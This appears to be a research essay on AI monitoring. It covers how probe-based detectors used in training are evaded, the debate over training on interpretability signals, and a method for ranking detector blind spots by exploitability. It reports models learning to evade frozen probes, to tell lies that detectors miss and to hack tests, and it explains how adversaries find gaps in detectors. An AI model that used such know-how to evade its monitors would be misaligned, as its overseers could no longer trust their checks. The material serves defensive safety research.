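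A refitted probe can also respond more to an answer's topic than to its harmfulness. When the researchers scored the trained Llama model's dessert recipe with a fresh probe, the word "bomb" scored highest. They see this as evidence that the harmful concept remains detectable. It could equally mean that the probe responds to words common in harmful texts, in which case it might miss a harmful answer without such words.

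### Refitting on the model's own answers

The toxicity experiment by Wehner and Fritz partly avoids the problem of fixed examples. They fit a probe on the model's own replies to toxic comments, which a text classifier labels. Refitting can therefore include new kinds of toxic replies if the classifier recognizes them.

They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, with DPO, using either the text classifier or probes to choose the preferred answers. Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic. The table shows the results, with AUROCs for old probes that had played no part in training and for new ones:

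| Source of the preferences | Toxic replies | AUROC of old held-out probes | AUROC of refitted probes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training on the text classifier lowered the probes' scores most, even though this training never used the activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with probe-based preferences favors keeping the features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones.

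The refitted probes in the top row did worse than the old ones, even though the trained model still contained the information they needed. An old probe, which is also linear, reaches 0.866 on the trained model, so refitting missed a better linear probe. One possible reason is a shortage of toxic examples. Wehner and Fritz fitted their probes on 500 replies each, and at a toxicity rate of 11%, only about 55 of those would be toxic. A low score after refitting can therefore mean that the model misbehaves too rarely to provide enough examples for fitting a probe.

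Wehner and Fritz also trained the model to imitate toxic comments, with a penalty whose gradients passed through a frozen probe. The frozen probe scored 0.942 after this training, compared with 0.974 after the same training without the penalty, and a refitted probe scored 0.973. The penalty barely reduced toxicity, as 35% of replies were toxic with it and 38% without it. All these results come from one run per setting, and Wehner and Fritz describe them as noisy.

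### Reading a frozen copy of the model

A developer can also keep the reward detector from becoming outdated by never letting it read the model being trained. At Goodfire, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model makes up. They used probes to find doubtful claims in an answer by Gemma 3 12B, then asked the model to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and that score became part of the reward.

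The researchers compute the reward by running the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model and reading the copy's activations. The same text always gets the same score, so training can't raise the reward through representation evasion. The reward also requires the text to be legible and on topic, which makes it harder to earn a high probe score with nonsense. This cost about $3,800 for 300 steps, about a ninetieth of the estimated cost of checking the claims with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search.

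The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims on its own. Correcting claims contributed 13 points, and another 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer, which reduced hallucinations in the text that followed. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model reduced hallucinations by about 31%, so much of the benefit came from running the detector while the model was writing.

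Prasad and colleagues then checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. In one run, using the probes to choose among the model's corrections gave essentially the same success rate with these activations as with the frozen copy's. They conclude that learning to correct claims was easier for the model than evading the probes, but say further optimization might change this.

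Having the detector read a frozen copy of the model doesn't prevent semantic evasion. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read only the original model, and their assistant still learned to tell lies that the detector missed. In their setup, honesty earned less than an undetected lie, whereas in Goodfire's, retracting a doubtful claim earned a good reward. Goodfire's evaluation relied on Gemini, which had also labelled the probes' training data. If Gemini wrongly accepts some kind of false claim, both the probes and the evaluation could miss it, although the researchers also checked labels by hand.

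### Adding discovered misses to the training data

Refitting on old examples can repair a stale probe, but fixing a gap that existed from the start usually requires new examples. A developer has to find cases the probe missed, label them correctly and add them to its training data.

The evidence suggests that retraining a detector on added cases works for cases of that kind and much less well for others. Kramár and colleagues closed an attention probe's long-context gap by training it on long prompts, but the probe still missed over a third of rewritten attacks. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from earlier runs, and it suppressed hacking in new runs, but with new seeds the activations drifted away from the probe again.

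These studies didn't repeatedly search for misses and retrain the detector within one training run, so they can't show whether new misses would eventually stop appearing. The closest comparison is the pre-launch testing of GPT-5.6. The UK AI Security Institute expected new jailbreaks even after OpenAI's fixes, but the result might be different for an internal detector alone.

A detector's misses are hard to find while bad behavior is rare. If 1% of 10,000 answers are bad and the detector catches 95% of them, it misses only five, and someone who reads unflagged answers at random has to check about 2,000 to find one. Misses become easy to find if training makes them common. When half of all answers are bad and the detector catches half of those, a third of the unflagged answers are misses. By then the model has already learned to exploit the detector's blind spot, so developers may have to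 return to an earlier version of the model as well as refit the detector.

The labels also have to come from something more reliable than the detector. Prasad and colleagues suggest sending cases to a more expensive checker when the probe's score is inconclusive. This would supply examples near the threshold but overlook false claims that score far below it. On the trained model's answers, their monitoring probes caught 56% to 61% of the false claims, so checking a random sample of the claims they didn't flag would provide many useful examples.

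A developer can sort a detector's known misses by kind to estimate how likely the next miss is to be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, puts this chance at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of misses. If 200 misses include 30 kinds that appear only once, the chance is about 15%. The estimate assumes that future misses come from the same source, but training against the repaired detector would change which misses the model produces.

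### The dispute over training on internal signals

Repairing a detector so that training can continue is controversial. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes the central argument, which is that developers should train only on a model's final output, because they rely on the tools that examine how it got there to learn when it misbehaves. According to this argument, if they train on such a tool, the model learns to defeat it, and the tool stops working where they need it most. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

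*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* applies this objection to a Goodfire method that splits a training update into parts with recognizable meanings and lets developers choose which parts to apply. The post leaves open whether the method differs enough from penalizing bad thoughts.

The experiments support part of Mowshowitz's argument. Models evaded frozen probes, and a developer relying on those probes would have seen no alarms. But newly trained probes could still detect the property, so training against one probe didn't prevent another from working. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents this as evidence against a categorical ban. It leaves open whether the result holds under stronger optimization, and its test was short, with 50 updates compared with 400 in the experiments by Wong and colleagues.

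*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) argues for studying whether internal signals can be useful in training. Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, points out that all training optimizes some imperfect measure of what developers want, and whether internal signals are worse measures than behavior is an empirical question. Internal signals could also let developers train for goals that are hard to specify from behavior, such as acting well for reasons other than being watched. Nanda doesn't yet trust any existing lie detector, so the value of these signals for auditing is also unsettled.

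Nanda also expects the risk to depend on what else the model could learn. If evasion is the only way to do well on a task, the detector has to withstand very strong pressure. When good behavior also earns a high reward, evasion only has to be harder to learn than the good behavior. Goodfire's hallucination results fit this view.

A commenter on Nanda's post worried that if a method seems to solve reward hacking, AI companies might use it unless someone has already shown that it hides the problem. The burden of proof should instead be on showing that it doesn't. Nanda replied that other researchers could easily test for such hiding, and that doing so is a high priority. That answers the scientific question, but it doesn't ensure that anyone runs the tests before a company uses the method.

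### Does refitting make the problem worse?

Nanda is more worried about probes that developers refit regularly than about frozen ones. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit a new one. Refitting the probe during training, say every 100 steps, would push the model to become harder for probes in general to read, and could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. Nanda concedes that refitting probably also makes the training more effective.

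Another commenter objected that if a refit can follow one shift in a model's activations, it can probably follow the next. Nanda replied that the pressure adds up over many rounds. The Zurich and Tübingen experiments support the commenter in the short run, because readability barely changed over 30 to 50 refits. But when the researchers fitted a new probe after each update, harmfulness became harder to read at some later layers, which is slight evidence for Nanda's view. Only longer runs can show whether this continues.

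Developers could also train the model to stay readable to detectors. Dingeto added small linear probes on the model's activations during training, with a loss that rewarded the model when the probes correctly identified chosen words in the text. In a model with 160 million parameters, new probes trained afterward identified 64 such words with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without this training.

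A naive version of the method failed for 512 words. Most of the words were absent from any given text, so the predictors reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", and fresh probes found nothing new. Giving present and absent words equal weight fixed this. It is unknown whether the method would work for deception, because it needs correct labels during training, and these are harder to compute for lies than for words.

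### A conditional defense

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models but thinks a different design might avoid the problem. He compares it to human compassion, in which believing that a distant friend is suffering affects what a person wants. In his view, separate parts of the brain hold beliefs and desires, and they learn in different ways. A signal based on the beliefs can change the desires without directly rewriting the beliefs to make them harder to read.

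Byrnes later corrected this argument. A system may already have two plans for deceiving someone, one that triggers the alarm and one that doesn't. The reward won't create the undetected plan, but if the system tries that plan by chance, it will learn to repeat it. The system could also reach such a plan gradually if partial steps earn some reward. This is semantic evasion, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiments. The separation Byrnes describes therefore protects at most against representation evasion, and current language models don't have separate parts for beliefs and desires. Byrnes thinks the design is worth studying but accepts that it may fail.

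### Keeping a detector out of training

A commenter on Nanda's post objects that even successful training on activations leaves the developer with nothing further to inspect, whereas a developer who trains on behavior can still check the model's reasoning and then its activations. If bad behavior disappears after training on activations, the developer needs a detector that was not used in training to tell whether the model improved or learned to hide the behavior.

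Nanda replies that internal signals aren't a single tool. If linear probes fail, nonlinear probes, models trained to describe activations, or probes for other properties might still work. This reply depends on the tools failing independently, and the evidence for that is mixed. The held-out probes of Wehner and Fritz remained accurate, but the gradient penalties of Fel and colleagues also damaged probes at layers the penalties hadn't used.

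Suppose 20% of training runs produce a dishonest model that has learned to evade the training detector, and a separate detector passes every honest model but misses 10% of the dishonest ones. About 2.4% of the models that pass the separate detector are then dishonest. If the same training has also weakened the separate detector, so that it misses 80% of the dishonest models, the share rises to about 17%, close to the 20% there would be with no check.

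A held-out detector can also lose its independence if developers respond to its alarms by using it as a training signal. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares repeated rounds of this to natural selection, where training removes the bad behaviors that the tools catch, later training produces new ones, and the ones that survive are those that every tool misses. According to the post, a single round is less dangerous. It proposes that companies evaluate the version of a model from before such training and keep that version as widely available as the new one. Auditors would then have a model that could not have adapted to their tools, but they would still have to establish that their findings apply to the version in use.

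## How to rank blind spots by exploitability

Thorough testing usually finds more blind spots than a developer has time to fix. The ranking has to reflect each blind spot's miss rate, how likely a particular adversary is to find it, and how much the adversary would gain from exploiting it. Ranking by miss rate alone could put a blind spot that no attacker will ever reach above one that attackers can use every day.

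The procedure below combines methods from research on detectors, rare failures and software security. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Name the adversary, what it can change and how many attempts it can make.
2. Group the detector's known misses into regions that a person could describe.
3. Test on new cases whether belonging to a region predicts a miss.
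4. Estimate how often the adversary's attempts land in each region.
5. Check that the bad behavior still works there.
6. Run the other available detectors on the same cases and count what all of them miss.
7. Fix the worst region, refit the detector and measure every region again.

### A simple score

Suppose an adversary makes *N* attempts. Each lands in a certain region with probability *p*, and the detector misses a share *m* of the bad cases there. If the attempts are independent, the chance of finding at least one miss is

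*F* = 1 − (1 − *p* · *m*)ᴺ

Having found one, the adversary can go back to the region, where each new attempt again escapes with probability *m*. Escaping is worth less if the bad behavior works poorly there, so let *s* be the share of its usual success that it keeps. The region's score is

*F* · *m* · *s*

This score is roughly the adversary's expected success on one attempt after its search, compared with an attempt with no detector. Scoring this way assumes that an adversary gains nothing if it finds no miss, and that if it does find one, it can tell why the miss worked.

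| Blind spot | *p* | *m* | *s* | Score at *N* = 10,000 | Score at *N* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Common gap | 0.02 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Common gap where the behavior mostly fails | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Random misses everywhere | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rare gap with no detection at all | 0.000001 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.63 |

The common gap comes first because 10,000 attempts will produce about 180 misses in it, so the adversary is almost certain to find it. If the bad behavior succeeds there only a tenth as often as usual, the score falls to a tenth. Random misses have no region the adversary can return to, so *p* is 1 and *m* is the detector's overall miss rate. The adversary will see about 500 of them in 10,000 attempts, but its next attempt still has only a 5% chance of escaping detection. The rare gap has the highest miss rate but comes last,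 because the adversary has only a 1% chance of finding it in 10,000 attempts. With a million attempts, that chance rises to 63% and the rare gap moves up to second.

*N* should count the attempts of everyone who shares what they learn. *SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating how often users get past a model's safeguards, starts from a stated fraction of adversarial users. If 0.1% of a service's million users are attackers and each makes ten attempts, *N* is 10,000 if the attackers all share what they learn, but 10 for an attacker who works alone.

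When attackers can reach a region at will, *F* is close to 1 and the score is just *m* · *s*. Google's tests show that the resulting order can differ between two detectors with nearly the same overall error. Kramár and colleagues compared the probe they selected (2.64% error) with one designed by AlphaEvolve, an automated system for improving programs (2.53%). If all the attacks work equally well, rewritten attacks are clearly the selected probe's worst gap, scoring 0.42 against 0.26 for multi-turn attacks. For the AlphaEvolve probe, multi-turn attacks score 0.32 and rewritten ones 0.28, which is too close to rank. The AlphaEvolve probe also missed 11% of known jailbreaks, compared with 2% for the selected probe. A developer who switched probes would therefore need a new ranking.

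### Finding regions and testing them

Sorting misses into regions by hand is slow. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on a language model's activations to recognize groups of online comments, and asked for human labels only for the comments that would help the classifier most. Groups that share vocabulary, such as comments about women, needed a few hundred labels. For some groups defined by readers' reactions, such as "disagree" or "sad", accuracy barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

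Blind spots with obvious shared words may therefore be the easiest for a defender to describe, and probably also for an attacker to guess. But Zhang and colleagues used groups that people had already defined. Their experiment shows how easily a program can learn the boundaries of a known group, and is weaker evidence that a program would discover a group nobody had thought of.

A defender who checks enough regions will also find some that look like blind spots only by chance. Suppose a detector misses 5% of bad cases at random, and the defender checks 100 regions with 20 bad cases in each. Seven or eight of those regions will show a miss rate of 15% or more, though none is a real blind spot. The standard remedy, which *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) describes, is to find regions on one set of data and measure their miss rates on another.

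The new data should also include bad cases from outside the region. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) counts a feature as a sign of systematic failure only if the error rate is much higher with the feature than without it. If the detector misses 60% of attacks written as stories and 58% of other attacks, the story format isn't a sign of systematic failure.

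Small samples also leave *m* uncertain. If a detector misses 27 of 30 new cases in a region, the estimated miss rate is 0.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.98. That is precise enough to rank the region above one with a miss rate of 0.3, but not above one with a rate of 0.8.

### Estimating how often attempts get there

A defender can estimate *p* for a common region by counting how many samples fall in it. But *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when *p* is much smaller than one divided by the number of samples, the count will almost always be zero, whether *p* is one in ten billion or far smaller. A deliberate search may still find an example, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding one failure doesn't reveal its probability.

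Importance sampling gets around this by drawing answers from a modified model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the modification. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the modified model by adding a direction associated with harmful answers to the original model's activations. If *P* is an answer's probability under the original model and *Q* its probability under the modified one, the estimate is

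average over the modified model's answers of (*P*/*Q*) · *h*

where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. For example, say that the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the modified one once in ten, with each harmful answer 1,000 times as likely as before. A sample of 500 answers from the modified model will contain about 50 harmful ones. Each counts as 0.001, so the average is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.0001, which is correct. Sampling the original model 500 times would usually find nothing.

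Angell and colleagues matched estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also showed that judging a model by a single answer per prompt can be misleading. Across 313 harmful requests, the most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of requests with both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of requests with Llama and 63.9% with Qwen. Even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate of *p* for one wording is weak evidence about *p* for another.

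To apply this to a detector, a defender can set *h* to 1 only when the answer is harmful, falls in the region and is missed by the detector. The result is an estimate of *p* · *m*, the product used to compute *F*.

The method fails if the modified model rarely produces some of the failures that the original model produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that the weights *P*/*Q* can then become so large that the estimate collapses. Blind spots could make this worse, because a defender who modifies the model along the detector's direction will mostly get cases that the detector recognizes, while cases in the blind spot may stay as rare as before. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and shifts effort toward partly written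 answers that look likely to end in the rare event. But it estimates that likelihood from internal representations, so the choice of signal matters here too.

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such failures from the prompts that came closest to causing them. For each prompt, they measure the probability *P* that the model shows the unwanted behavior. They find that for the most dangerous prompts, −ln(−ln *P*) rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit this line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

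In effect, −ln *P* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the top one in 100 prompts has a *P* of 0.001 and the top one in 1,000 has 0.01. −ln *P* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Reducing it by a third again gives about 3.1, so the top one in 10,000 should have a *P* of about 0.05, and the top one in 100,000 should have about 0.13.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. These forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish the common gap from the rare one in the worked cases, where *p* differs by a factor of 20,000, but not to rank regions with similar values of *p*. They also assume that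 prompts after release resemble those in the test, and the researchers note that real adversaries may adapt.

A limited sampling budget should go where more samples could change the ranking. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses early results and similarities between prompts to study which prompts that haven't failed yet deserve more attempts. In the worked cases, more samples from the common gap would be wasted because *F* is already almost 1.

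### Whether the behavior still works

A defender can estimate *s* by running the same task inside and outside the region with the detector switched off. For the two answer formats that lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy in Anthropic's tests, *s* would be about 0.66 and 0.44. These values can change with a new model, because a more capable model may answer well even in an awkward format.

### Whether other detectors miss the same cases

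A blind spot matters less if another detector covers it. With two detectors, *m* should be the share of cases that both miss. If one detector misses 90% of the cases in the common gap and a second independently misses 20%, then 18% of the cases get past both, and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.18. But if the second misses 80% of the cases the first misses, the score only falls to 0.72.

You can't tell which of these applies from the second detector's average accuracy or from the correlation between the two detectors' scores. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) tested 24 language models as monitors for backdoors hidden in Python programs. For each of the 276 possible pairs, Jha measured how closely the two monitors' scores on backdoored programs agreed and how much the pair improved on its better member. The correlation between these two measures was only 0.05, so picking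 monitors that disagree would have been almost useless.

Jha explains this by splitting agreement into two parts: agreement because some backdoors are easy for all monitors, and agreement because monitors share errors unrelated to how easy a backdoor is. The two parts were related to the improvement from combining monitors in opposite directions (−0.25 and +0.26), so they nearly cancelled out. Weak monitors often disagreed because they made different errors, which doesn't mean that one corrected the other's errors. Better monitors agreed more, and combining them helped less. Pairing models from different families didn't measurably help.

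Other studies of text-reading models also found shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models that both get a question wrong are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of automated judge, so passing cases from one to the other helped little. The judges that lost accuracy together in Wong and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern.

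Pairing a probe with a text reader looks more promising. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations their probe was least certain about to a language model and averaged the two scores. This beat the probe alone even when the language model was the weaker detector, which suggests that the two made different errors. But nobody was trying to evade either detector, so a defender should still run both on every known case in the region and count the cases that both miss.

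### Refitting and measuring again

After a fix, every row of the ranking needs new measurements, because a change that closes one gap can open another. A small drop in *m* after one refit could also come from a different random starting point rather than from the fix. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and found that results could vary substantially. The probe that did best on their validation data was often not the best on the test data. Repeating the refit a few times would show how large such differences are.

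If the monitored model itself has changed, the refit also serves as a test of whether the old probe was merely out of date.

### Why training also needs a reward condition

An outside attacker has a goal and keeps looking for a way to reach it. Training optimizes only for reward, so it moves a model away from a blind spot whenever other behavior earns more reward. A high score is therefore not enough to make a blind spot exploitable by a model in training.

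The programming task that Wong and colleagues used makes this concrete. If *s* is the chance that a hack passes the tests, then with the task's rewards of 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing, and its 3-point penalty, a hack in a given region earns on average

0.5 + 3*s* − 3(1 − *m*)

An honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3*q*, where *q* is the model's chance of solving the problem, if false alarms are negligible. Hacking therefore pays more when

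*s* + *m* − 1 > *q*

At the 35% solve rate from that experiment, the common gap meets the condition, with a left side of 0.9. The rare gap also meets it, with a left side of 1, but by the earlier calculation training has only about a 10% chance of reaching that gap. The left side is 0 for the common gap where hacks mostly fail and 0.05 for the random misses, so honest work earns more reward in both cases.

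An average *q* can hide exceptions. *q* is zero on a problem the model never solves, so even random detector misses give hacking a slightly higher expected reward than an honest attempt. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so a developer should check the condition separately on hard problems.

In this calculation, *s* measures reward, not harm. Code that overwrites its tests can earn full marks, and so have an *s* of 1, while being worthless to the developer. A KL penalty makes the condition stricter, because the extra reward must also outweigh the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training can also raise *m* by changing the activations, so a ranking made before training will go out of date.

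### How software security ranks flaws

Software companies and their customers also know of far more flaws than they can fix quickly, and they use separate scores for severity and likelihood. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains that EPSS leaves out the damage an attack would do and an organization's own defenses. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) reports that defenders often combine the two scores with other information.

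Likelihood matters because attackers ignore most known flaws. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that about 6% have ever been seen in attacks, and NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a study that found 5%. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks such attacks, put the figure for 2025 at barely 1% of disclosed flaws. These figures depend on how long researchers wait for attacks to appear and what evidence they accept.

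AI is also making software flaws easier to find. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to search for them, reported more than 23,000 findings. Only 126 had been published in the standard catalogue, and VulnCheck could confirm attacks on just one of those. Automated searches for detector blind spots could produce a similarly long list, most of it irrelevant to real attackers.

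Filtering by severity alone does little to shorten such a list. A rule to fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more can cover over half of all published flaws, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. The company helped create EPSS and released a fifth version in June 2026. On the company's measure of how well a model ranks exploited flaws above others, the new version scored 0.633 and the previous one 0.514, compared with about 0.025 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

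In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested CVSS and the previous version of EPSS under a fixed budget. They ranked flaws by each score 30 days after publication and selected the top 5%. They checked which flaws the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its list of known exploited flaws over the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Number ranked | Later listed as exploited | In EPSS's top 5% | In CVSS's top 5% | In neither |
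|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| March–December 2025 | 38,368 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January–March 2026 | 15,141 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A random 5% of the 2025 flaws would have included about two of the 40, so EPSS did about eight times as well as chance. Even so, more than half of the exploited flaws were in neither selection. The 2026 numbers are too small to say which score was better.

CVSS also had a problem with ties. In 2025, 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8 for 1,678 places, so the tie-breaking rule decided most of the list. The blind-spot score will also produce near-ties, because *F* is almost 1 for every common region. A developer should decide in advance how to break them, for example by severity or by how much work a fix takes.

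Severity should stay in its own column for blind spots too. If a region with a score of 0.9 lets through insults and one with a score of 0.05 lets through instructions for a biological weapon, most developers would fix the second region first. Multiplying the score by a number for severity would hide that judgement. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, another framework from software security, doesn't use a single score. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* explains that defenders answer questions about exploitation, exposure and impact, and the answers lead to a decision.

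EPSS has a large record of real attacks, which a blind-spot score lacks. In its description of the previous version, *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that the developers had evidence of about 12,000 flaws exploited every month. They can compare their predictions with what happened and correct them. Detectors have no such record, so a blind-spot score of 0.63 doesn't mean that 63% of similar gaps will lead to successful attacks.

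### Objections to the score

**Attempts aren't independent.** An attacker's 10,000 prompts may be variations on only 100 ideas. If all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, *N* is effectively 100. The common gap's score then falls from 0.90 to 0.75, and the rare gap's falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. A defender can account for this by counting distinct approaches instead of messages, though deciding which approaches are distinct is partly a matter of judgement.

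**Real searches are guided.** Attackers learn from feedback and experience, so their *p* can be much higher than that of a random search. In the tests behind the *AI Security Leaderboard*, combinations that experts chose were universal jailbreaks 12 to 26 times as often as random ones. If experts could make *p* 25 times higher for the rare gap, the gap's score at 10,000 attempts would be 0.22 instead of 0.01, and it would rank second. For small values, *F* depends almost entirely on the product *N* · *p* · *m*, so better guidance has the same effect as more attempts. A defender who doesn't know how skilled the attackers are can calculate the score for several values of *p*.

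**Unknown regions get no score.** This is the ranking's most serious weakness. Misses that fit no known region should have their own row, and treating them as random gives a minimum score. For example, if a detector seems to miss 3% of the remaining bad cases at random, that row would score 0.03. But those misses could all come from an undiscovered region that makes up 3% of the cases and that the detector always misses. An adversary with 10,000 attempts would almost certainly find that region, and its true score would be close to 1.

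Deliberately searching for failures helps, but Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. A developer therefore needs to keep part of the budget for checking random cases outside the known regions.

**The ranking depends on how many attempts the adversary can make.** The rare gap outranks the random misses above about 51,000 attempts, and the gap where the behavior mostly fails above about 94,000. Above 2.3 million attempts, it ranks first because its miss rate is slightly higher than the common gap's. A score therefore means little without a stated *N*. Attackers who obtain the detector's weights may also require a separate ranking, since they can replace much of the search with direct calculation.

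### Decisions the ranking can support

Despite these weaknesses, a rough order is enough for some decisions. The common gap scores 0.90 at both 10,000 and a million attempts, and still 0.75 if only 100 attempts are distinct, so a developer can fix it first without knowing exactly who the adversary is. The rare gap's score depends heavily on *N* and *p*, so estimating them better may be more useful at first than fixing the gap.

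The score also helps compare repairs. A second detector that misses most of the cases the first one misses might lower the common gap's score from 0.90 to 0.72, while new training examples that cut the miss rate to 0.3 would lower the score to 0.30. If both repairs take the same resources and cause equally many false alarms, the new examples are the better choice.

The reward condition can help a developer decide whether to let the detector affect the reward during training. If a region is easy to reach and hacking earns more reward there than honest work, the developer can fix the region first, change the rewards, or use the detector only to log results. A region that fails the condition can wait, but the developer should recalculate when the problems get harder or the penalty changes.

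A low score can justify leaving a gap open for now, provided the developer records why the score is low. If attacks work poorly there, the developer should test *s* again when the model becomes more capable. If attackers rarely reach the region, a published jailbreak that leads straight to it invalidates the old estimate of *p*.
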